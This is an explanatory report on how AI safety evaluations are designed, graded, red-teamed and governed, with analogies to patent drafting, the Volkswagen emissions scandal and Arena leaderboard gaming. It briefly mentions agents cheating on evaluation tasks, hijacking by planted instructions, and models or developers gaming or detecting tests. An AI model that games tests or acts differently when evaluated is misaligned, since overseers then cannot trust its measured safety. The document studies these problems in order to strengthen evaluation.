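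The Network's last step, debugging, should catch many of these problems. The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs, read the records of failed and odd ones, and use language models to scan the rest. AISI and CAISI staff give detailed instructions for this work in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The scan also needs a rubric. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing one by starting with a general question, reading records, and narrowing the question to specific conditions. Two teams that narrow the question differently could find different amounts of cheating in the same records.

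### Rubrics and LLM judges

An automatic test can check whether a program runs, but a human or LLM judge has to decide whether an answer about pathogens is dangerously detailed. The Network advises evaluators to compare an LLM judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample, and to consider using several judges or rubrics.

A judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still distort the result. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It grades about 95% of the answers correctly. Yet it reports a harmful rate of

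0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%

which is almost double the true rate. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them, so it is worth reporting them separately rather than as a single figure for accuracy.

Agreement between two graders can mislead in the same way. If each calls 10% of the answers harmful at random, they'll agree 82% of the time by luck. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is

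κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If these graders agree on 90% of the answers, κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest test of a judge's instructions. Zhang collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade all of them under 12 sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. Zhang varied whether the judge was told to examine each claim separately or give an overall verdict, and whether it was given an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

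For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the judge's instructions. The range for GPT-4.1 was 2.1 points, and the average range across the six models was 13.4 points. Most of the variation came from wording that looks trivial. Rewording the same instructions, with the structure and persona held fixed, still moved the result by 10.8 points on average. One of the stricter versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

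The average kappa between the 12 versions was 0.62, and it fell to 0.47 when Zhang divided the instructions among three judge models. The lower figure is harder to interpret because both the judge and the wording changed.

The share of responses graded as harmful changed by 39.6 points for copyright requests, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological topics, 3.5 for cybercrime and none for harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it probably accounts for most of the overall instability. People disagree far more about whether paraphrasing a song is harmful than about whether instructions for making a weapon are. The finding is therefore less worrying for tests of catastrophic risk than the overall figure suggests.

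Zhang's study can't show which wording is right, since no human graded the answers. *Style Over Substance* (2026) includes a human check. The researchers changed only the text around existing replies, for example by putting a refusal before an unchanged harmful answer. One judge changed its verdict on 19.9% of replies, while others given the same altered replies did so on 0.4% to 3.5%. A person examined 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as the judge's mistakes.

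A rubric that instructed the judge to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only usable harmful content cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. The original rubric's warning that a refusal followed by working details is unsafe had not been enough on its own. The choice of judge still mattered, since eight judges all agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered replies and differed on which of the tested models was the safest.

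### Red-team briefs

A red-team brief leaves more to the tester than an evaluation protocol does, but it still sets several conditions that affect how many problems testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by software. In some briefs, the only instruction was to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Some did not define harm. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

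The list of target harms limits what a team can report. A team looking for bad medical advice may never try the prompts that would expose a cybersecurity weakness, so readers cannot tell from its clean report whether that weakness exists. Feffer and colleagues therefore describe risk coverage as a decision by the exercise's designers rather than a discovery by the testers.

A report that a red team found no serious flaws means almost nothing unless it also says how many hours the team worked. If a flaw takes a team 20 hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour, then the chance of finding it within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20). That is about 2% for thirty minutes and 98% for two 40-hour weeks.

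The stopping rule also affects the result. If a team stops at the first serious flaw, it will report one flaw whether the system has one or fifty. Continuing until new attempts no longer find new flaws gives a much better idea of how many there are, but nobody can tell in advance how long that will take.

The brief should also define what counts as a finding. If testers collect 30 harmful replies using variations on three tricks, the report could list 30 findings or three. If the brief counts only tricks that work in at least three of five tries, and each of the three tricks works one time in five, the testers have about a 6% chance of confirming any given one. The report would then most likely list no findings, even though an attacker who could keep trying would eventually get a harmful reply.

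#### Controlled comparisons of instructions

Feffer and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on briefs, with AI agents in place of human red teamers. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and each attack was tried on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The attacking model, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

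Attacks succeeded more often when the brief named a broad kind of harm or one very specific example than when it named something in between. They also succeeded more often with short or long briefs than with medium-length ones. Briefs with examples were associated with more successful attacks, while briefs that defined the harm were associated with fewer. The patterns held when the researchers used a leading model as attacker and target.

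The results on detail are more reliable because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately. The five original briefs already differed in length, examples and definitions, as well as in many other ways, so it is hard to be sure which feature made the difference. A clear definition of harm makes findings easier to compare, but if the association is causal, it may also lead testers to find fewer of them, possibly because it narrows the range of things an attacker tries.

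There appears to be no similar experiment in which comparable groups of human red teamers attack the same system with different briefs. Research on crowd workers suggests that clear instructions and examples affect how well people carry out a task, but an agent following a prompt is a poor substitute for a bored or inventive human. Feffer and colleagues also kept the time limit and reporting format fixed, so their experiment can't show how much those matter.

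A red team that follows its brief too closely can miss weaknesses. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. CAISI concluded from experiments on hijacking that evaluations need to adapt, because new red teaming can expose weaknesses in systems that already resist the known attacks. A red team that tried only the known attacks listed in its brief would report no weaknesses in such a system.

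### When a setting reverses the decision

A different setting reverses a decision only if the threshold lies between the two scores. Suppose a regulator rejected any model with more than 10% harmful answers. By a rough count from Zhang's figures, DeepSeek V3 would fail under all 12 sets of instructions, while GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would pass under all 12. Kimi K2.5 would fail under six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine and GLM-5 under ten. With a threshold of 5% or 20%, the verdict would still depend on the instructions for three of the six models. With a threshold of 40%, all six would pass every time.

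Changing the number of attempts can reverse more verdicts than that. Suppose every task is equally hard and the threshold is 50%. Allowing ten attempts at each task instead of one, and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, would change the verdict for every model that solves between about 7% and 50% of tasks on one attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the range is narrower, but it would still include many of the models people argue about.

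Token budgets mostly affect when a model crosses a threshold in testing. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would take about 13 months to make the gain from 2 hours to 14 that a larger budget produced, so evaluators who kept to the small budget might have recognised the same ability a year late. The real delay was probably shorter, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outpaced the trend. AISI found that both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite even with the small budget, and for models that strong, no reasonable budget would change the verdict. But for a company deciding whether to release a model now, learning of an ability even a few months late can be as bad as getting a wrong answer.

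How much a shift matters also depends on how people use the score. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270, but it could still reach a conclusion because it had other evidence. Under a rule that turned the number directly into a verdict, the result could have depended on which estimate was used. The threshold can also be arbitrary. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* points out that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. One success in twenty may be enough for a criminal who can try again for $10 but useless to one who gets a single chance.

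The safety margin that the EU's Code requires could absorb some of these effects. A margin of five points would cover the cheating that CAISI found, or the effect of a larger budget on software tasks that already have a generous one. It wouldn't cover a change from one attempt to five, or a grader as faulty as some that Zhu and colleagues examined. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score across a range of budgets rather than at just one. If developers did the same for the number of attempts, readers could see whether the score crosses the threshold anywhere in the range, and so whether the verdict depends on the protocol.

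## Who writes the manuals

An evaluator can move a model across a danger threshold by counting a success in any of five attempts instead of allowing just one, so it matters who makes that choice. People at government institutes, AI companies, non-profits, contractors and standards committees make these choices. They often work together, but they don't necessarily share control.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of authority over an evaluation. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority covers the tasks, data or languages that someone contributes under another organisation's rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, money and model access the test needs. In these terms, a manual's author is whoever holds framework authority.

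Adan and colleagues classified what each member institute did in three joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Its staff are co-authors of the report, but there is no record that they ran a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so they could have missed unrecorded work.

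### Five kinds of author and who pays them

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guide to automated evaluation on its members' work and on AI 800-2. The US standards agency NIST had invited public comment on AI 800-2, which was a draft. The Network had earlier issued a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul between members, companies and civil society groups. The members completed the guide at about the same time, so anyone who first saw it in Seoul had little chance to change it.

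AI companies pay for their own evaluation teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, described its member firms' practices in a technical report on third-party assessments. Typically, an internal team first assesses what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can confirm or supplement either stage "where appropriate", and presumably the company decides when outside involvement is appropriate.

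*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, a manual from the non-profit RAND, draws on established practices from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It arranges them by stage, from designing a test to documenting it. The manual is intended partly for developers covered by the EU's strictest rules.

Non-profits need donors, who may have ties to the industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of those companies. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run a fund for assessments, with input from industry and civil society. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and list approved evaluation methods, so the body paying for assessments would also write part of the manual.

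Contractors may work for both governments and AI developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to develop an evaluation: a government can do it alone, work with a contractor, give grants to third parties or leave it to the AI company. Irregular ran token-budget tests alongside AISI and also sells testing services to developers. Its staff wrote *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which the Network lists among its references. A contractor sees many systems from the inside, which few other authors do, but it has to keep both governments and developers as clients.

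Standards committees have the most formal drafting process but have so far specified the least about test settings. NIST plans to give the international standards bodies ISO and IEC a "zero draft" on AI testing as a starting point. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national committee. It wants the standard to be a general framework and does not expect the draft to prescribe specific methods, so someone else will still have to choose the number of attempts and the rubric. Committee members usually work at their employers' expense, which favours organisations that can spare staff for several years.

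Readers of a test result often can't tell which of these interests influenced it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of an evaluation, found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they had.

### Rules inside software

An evaluator can also adopt another organisation's rules by installing its software. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for building, running and scoring tests of AI models. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Each has to come with a prompt, a way of grading and a way of combining attempts, so anyone who runs one unchanged accepts those choices.

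Suppose a toolkit runs each task once by default. A team in a hurry will probably keep that setting and report a much lower score than it would have with five attempts per task, even though nobody on the team decided that one attempt was the right test of the danger.

The safety lab Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework. Apollo said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves", and it now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code, and other government institutes have adopted it. These organisations chose Inspect to save work, and they can still write their own tasks and change any default. Teams with less experience are more likely to keep the defaults, though there seems to be no published count of how many do.

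In June 2026 AISI followed with the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the equipment a testing organisation needs. AISI invites others to use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". The Playbook has five layers, and decisions in any of them could affect a score. The last column gives possible examples, but AISI does not prescribe these settings.

| Layer | What it covers | A choice that could change a result |
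|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Building and scoring tests | How to combine several attempts |
| Isolate | Containing untrusted code | Whether an agent can reach the internet |
| Connect | Managing calls to model providers, including their cost | A spending cap that also limits tokens |
| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing power | Who can see the items held back for the final score |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models | Whether to compress the weights to save memory |

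In AISI's own hacking tests, some abilities appeared only with tens of millions of tokens. An engineer who caps token use, perhaps as a routine setting, can therefore end up deciding which abilities are counted.

Sharing software also changes how errors spread. Suppose five teams each write their own grader, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. The chance that at least one team has a faulty grader is 41%, but the chance that all five do is only one in 100,000. If the teams share one grader, both figures are 10%. Any fault then affects every result in the same direction, and comparing the teams' results won't expose it. But a shared grader gets more scrutiny. Over 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code, so its graders may well have fewer faults than one written by a small team alone. A correction can also reach all the users who update.

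### Scoring the evaluators

Other manuals determine who may do the testing. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to involve qualified independent evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office has to judge whether the ones they choose are good enough. It has proposed a scoring system for this.

According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office invited experts on 12 June to apply by 21 June for a workshop on the requirements. It selected people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record of writing about AI governance, such as "prominent white papers". Members of the Office's existing Network of Evaluators who focused on the topic only had to mention their membership. The Office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended the online workshop on 15 July.

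The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on the outcome. The Office wants to score evaluators on two things:

- **Qualification:** expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, and the skills to evaluate systemic risk.
- **Independence:** freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

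Participants gave mostly practical responses, asking for clarifications to the scoring system and suggesting criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office reports positive feedback, questions and concerns, and says its views may change as the field develops. It also speaks of communicating "(parts of)" the system, which suggests some of the scoring could stay internal.

How the Office combines the scores could matter as much as the criteria. For example, an experienced firm that earns most of its income from AI developers might get 9 out of 10 for qualification but 4 for independence, while a new university team gets 5 and 9. If evaluators need an average of 6, both qualify, with 6.5 and 7. If they need at least 5 on each scale, only the team qualifies. If they need at least 6 on each, neither does, and the developer has to look elsewhere or explain why it found no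 suitable evaluator.

A demand for a track record also favours organisations that already have one. Kenya's institute, with no documented experience of running models in the joint tests, might score poorly on skill even if its tasks were excellent. Established firms can have a similar problem, because confidentiality agreements may forbid them from mentioning their best work. Because of the workshop's selection rules, the organisations that attended were also the ones likely to do well under a demand for experience. Those rules were a sensible way to get informed advice, but a newcomer with an objection had nine days to apply and little experience to list on the form.

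The Office's July proposal covers evaluators whom developers engage. It leaves out the Office's own scientific panel and the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to test a model. The proposal isn't law, but a developer choosing between two firms would still be unwise to pick the one with the lower score, for the reasons that Parrillo found in American agencies.

Evaluators have also written their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers matters such as access to the model, payment that depends on the findings, and when an evaluator should step aside. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, applies similar terms to evaluators who work temporarily inside a company. Under its terms, no AI company should own or govern these evaluators or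 have other significant business with them, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control. The letter lists METR and two other organisations as early adopters of AEF-1.

The letter bans payment that depends on the findings, but an ordinary fee can create nearly the same pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from one developer, and a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Publishing the report would cost the evaluator an expected $300,000, even though the contract contains no penalty for it. The signatories seem aware of this, because they also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

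On 27 November the AI Office announced another workshop, this one on embedded evaluators, for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should have public grades and who might award them, and suggests a regulator such as the Office as one possibility. It also asks how to give credit for confidential work. It links to the Forum's letter and a set of principles from Apollo Research as examples of what a proposal might contain.

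### Who cites whom

The manuals draw heavily on one another. The EU's Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which had already appeared in Paskov and colleagues' 2024 proposal. RAND's suggestions for achieving them have Paskov as lead author. The Network's guide in turn cites the Code's requirement and refers readers to RAND for advice on one kind of study, to METR's example protocol for testing agents, and to AISI's protocol for elicitation.

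Of the 27 works in the guide's bibliography, nine come from public bodies in the Network's member countries or the EU. One AISI researcher co-wrote seven others. The two software toolkits that the guide recommends, Inspect and Moonshot, come from the UK and Singapore, both members. Outside the Network, Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote Thurnherr's paper and Adan's, and signed the Forum's letter.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. The field is small and new, and its members have to cite whoever has done the work. Some of the shared advice would also stand without any citation. For example, the warning against choosing and scoring a prompt on the same items follows from simple statistics. The three qualities in the Code are ordinary terms from experimental science, so it is unsurprising that the manuals agree on them. NIST staff also found cheating in their own test records, which gave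 other authors a reason to warn about it.

Agreement between manuals on numbers deserves more suspicion. The Network's percentages for dividing test items between tuning and the final score are only a rule of thumb, and its guide refers readers to AISI's elicitation protocol for more detail. If the next five manuals repeat these percentages, a reader may take them for a finding, even though they all come from one source.

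Wider consultation can help, but the experts chosen may come from the same circle. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, mentions an ongoing Delphi study on consensus standards. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, so no one person can dominate. But the review that supplied the study's material relied on highly cited work, which the paper acknowledges may under-represent emerging or marginal views. A widely cited practice will therefore do well in such a process even if no one has tested it.

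Agreement between manuals is decent evidence for practices that someone has measured or can derive, and weak evidence for other practices. Ten manuals with overlapping authors are weaker evidence than ten written independently that give the same advice. Teams outside this group of authors could run the same evaluation twice, once following the shared advice and once following their own, and compare how well each set of results predicts the model's later behaviour.

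### Who should write them

#### Auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that auditors should define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already selected. The best support comes from the platform audits, where EY accepted Meta's definitions of vague legal terms. An auditor who controls the criteria can also change them if a problem emerges during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process, but they want auditors to be free to choose specific methods.

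The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all advanced AI, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor's freedom to choose a metric matters less at the lower levels, since the company may still supply the facts that go into it.

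The proposal handles competence fairly well. Few firms understand biology, computer security and corporate governance, so the paper suggests subcontracting or joint teams. Conflicts of interest are harder to address, because an auditor who writes the criteria and depends on the client's fee can write easy ones. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

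The paper has 48 authors, and several work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. None lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation. At least nine of them later signed the Forum's letter. They know the work first-hand, but some of their employers would gain business and authority from the plan. That is a reason to want someone else to approve the rules, but not to reject the plan, since the people best placed to design an audit will usually be people who do audits.

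#### A public or independent body

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with crash tests for cars and safety checks on toys, where buyers don't have to trust the manufacturer's own assessment.

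Neutral assignment deals with conflicts of interest better than disclosure does. Suppose five auditors are available and only one of them would pass a borderline company. A company that knows which auditor that is and is free to choose will pass every time, but it will pass only one time in five if the clearinghouse picks at random. Auditors would also have much less reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency would no longer bring in clients.

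The plan covers who audits in more detail than what they measure. Minimum standards for auditors would leave many of the test settings to each firm, so two assigned auditors could still reach opposite verdicts. The fee is also voluntary, and companies have less reason to pay it the more they have to hide. The memo relies on accredited private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same political pressure.

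Inspect is good evidence against the usual objection to public authorship, that governments lack the skill. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models professionally, replaced its own software with Inspect, built by the government institute AISI. AISI may be unusual, though, and governments have their own interests. The Network lists trusted adoption of AI as one purpose of its guide, so its members might be reluctant to write a test that most products on the market would fail.

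#### Developers

Companies have the strongest claim to competence in writing the manuals. A developer knows what went into the training data, and so which test questions the model may have seen. It also knows which tools bring out the model's best performance and where the safeguards are weakest. An outsider without this knowledge can write a test that looks demanding but measures very little. The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement, in which internal teams do the assessment and outsiders confirm it, follows from that advantage.

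A company that writes the test it then has to pass has a conflict of interest. Thurnherr and colleagues note that developing an evaluation and running it are sometimes hard to separate. A company's staff may help an outside evaluator with the prompts and unintentionally influence what the test covers.

But a company can share what it knows without writing the manual. In its letter, the Forum asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, along with candid conversations with staff. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Together, these ideas suggest dividing up the manual. Developers would supply the facts about the model, evaluators would choose the tasks and the grading, and a public body would set the threshold and assign the evaluator. Evaluators would also be less tempted to please a client, because they could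 no longer move the pass mark. But unless evaluators have a legal right to access like the Commission's, a developer that dislikes their choice of tasks can refuse to let them in.

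## How evaluated companies and rule-makers write to the manual

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's tasks can keep the evaluator out, or it can prepare for the tasks by changing its product or paperwork to fit what the evaluator looks for. Rule-makers also sometimes draft new rules around the manuals assessors already use.

### Patent claims worded for the examiner

For decades, patent applicants have worded their claims to fit the examiners' manual. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. A software company that might once have claimed "a computer-readable medium storing instructions that rank search results" would probably now claim "a non-transitory computer-readable medium" storing the same instructions.

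The word "non-transitory" in patent claims goes back to 2007, when the Federal Circuit held that nobody can patent a signal as such. Examiners have to read a claim as broadly as its words reasonably allow, so a "computer-readable medium" could be a radio wave as well as a disk. In a 2010 notice, reprinted in USPTO's *Subject Matter Eligibility of Computer Readable Media* (2011), the patent office suggested that applicants add "non-transitory" to avoid rejection. In 1987 it had similarly suggested "non-human" for claims on animals.

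Applicants took the advice. In *The Rise of 'Non-Transitory' Claims*, the patent scholar Dennis Crouch (2024) reports that the share of US utility patents with claims using "non-transitory" rose from virtually zero to nearly 22% in 15 years. The growth of software must explain some of the rise, but not why so many applicants chose the same word. In its 2012 training materials, the office called the word "simply one option". IBM left it out of one application and claimed a "machine readable storage medium". The examiner rejected the claim and the appeal board agreed, because nothing in the application ruled out signals (Crouch, 2013).

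Muffo and Jinks (2011) warned in *The Unintended Effects of a Patent Office Memorandum* that the safe wording could give infringers an easy loophole. Presumably a rival that only transmits a program could argue that it never made or sold a non-transitory medium.

#### Choosing the examiner

Patent applicants can also word an application to influence who examines it. The patent office assigns each application to a specialist unit by subject, and units differ greatly in how often they reject applications. Crouch (2026), in *An Old Trick in the Patent Book*, traces this "targeted drafting" to Alexander Graham Bell, who titled his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". Bell got the patent in three weeks. The US government later alleged that the vague wording had kept the examiner from searching for earlier work on transmitting speech, but the patent survived the challenge.

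Vendors now sell tools that predict which unit will get a patent application and suggest wording to steer it elsewhere. A contributor to IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) called the choice of unit "nearly dispositive" in many cases. Whether the practice has grown is less clear. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) cites an observation that far fewer recent filings were landing in the business-method class. But lawyers at Harness IP (2017) had seen no significant increase in shopping for units, and noted that applicants also did it before *Alice*.

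The aftermath of *Alice*, the Supreme Court's 2014 decision that made software and business methods harder to patent, shows how much applicants have to gain from writing to the manual. *Sixteen Years of §101* (Crouch, 2026) analysed several million rejections and measured the share made on the ground that the invention was of a kind nobody can patent. In the business-method units, that share jumped from 30–40% to about 90% after *Alice*. It fell to about 50% after the patent office issued new guidance and trained its examiners in January 2019, although no court had changed the law. This is some of the best evidence that a manual can change results under a fixed statute. The share later gradually rose to the high fifties while the guidance stayed the same, so the text wasn't the only influence.

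Courts do not defer to the 2019 guidance. A company can therefore word its claims to satisfy the examiner and get a patent, then have a court invalidate the patent when the company sues someone for infringement.

There is weaker evidence that applicants respond to examiners' habits as well as to official advice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that tying a process to a machine or a physical transformation was only a clue that it was patentable. In *To Bilski, and Beyond*, Maslar and Mehta (2016) found that examiners still treated this as the sole test for some business methods. They also found that applicants used machine or transformation wording in 3% of business-method applications and in almost no telecommunications applications. Even if the difference is real, 3% is a small response. Maslar and Mehta also don't make clear how many applications the percentages refer to, and they warn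 against drawing causal conclusions.

### Meeting, optimising for and detecting an emissions test

Car makers have gone further than patent lawyers. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. A manufacturer can pass the test by fitting equipment that cleans the car's exhaust wherever it is driven.

A company can also optimise for the test. Under Europe's old emissions test for cars, manufacturers could use low-friction tyres and choose a favourable temperature within the permitted range. Much of this was legal, but it helped widen the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that this gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015.

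Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested on rollers, and only then ran the emission controls in full. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The EPA made this public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road with portable instruments. Their Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

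All of these cars pass the certification test, so a certificate can't distinguish them. In a road test, the clean car performs about as well as it did on the rollers, the optimised car somewhat worse, and the car with a defeat device far worse. AI developers can respond to evaluations in much the same ways.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that

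P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclose this, and say Cohere's experience of submitting models prompted the study.

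To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a provider that can publish whichever score is higher still gets a better rank from that noise.

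The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, figures that are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote.

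Both sides can be partly right, because the best of many variants is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of τ, and luck in the voting adds an independent error with a standard deviation of ε. If both follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will score on average about

1.87 × √(τ² + ε²)

above the mean. The share of this lead that survives a fresh vote is τ²/(τ² + ε²). If τ and ε are both 10 points, the winner leads by about 26 points at first, and about 13 of them are real. Arena calls helping providers find their best models "a good thing", and for those 13 points it has a case.

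Luck inflates the top score in a ranking even when nobody tests in private. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for this and applies it to 14 benchmarks. The correction adjusted the leading model's score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, which is trivial on some benchmarks but could decide first place on others.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model that went through private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. This should remove most of the luck from the score. But providers may still test many variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested limiting providers to three variants at a time.

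Providers whose models appear on Arena shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, more votes won't make the score accurate for the released model. Llama 4 shows why this matters. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that its results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

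Companies can also buy information about how to do well. Arena sells developers and other companies detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### Training on the test's questions

Private testing also lets a provider collect Arena's prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful because users repeat some of them. In Singh and colleagues' data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

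The researchers then measured how much such data helps. They trained a small Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

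| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while the MMLU score slipped. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the kind of question asked on Arena. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an LLM judge and no human votes, so it can't show a gain on Arena itself. The comparison with MMLU is also weak, because training on conversations could make a model better at conversation in general without raising its score on a multiple-choice exam. A better check would have used open-ended questions from people who had never visited Arena.

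Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the providers to help them improve their models, whereas the European Commission, in its own evaluations, can make a developer switch off logs that would reveal the questions.

### Models that recognise a test

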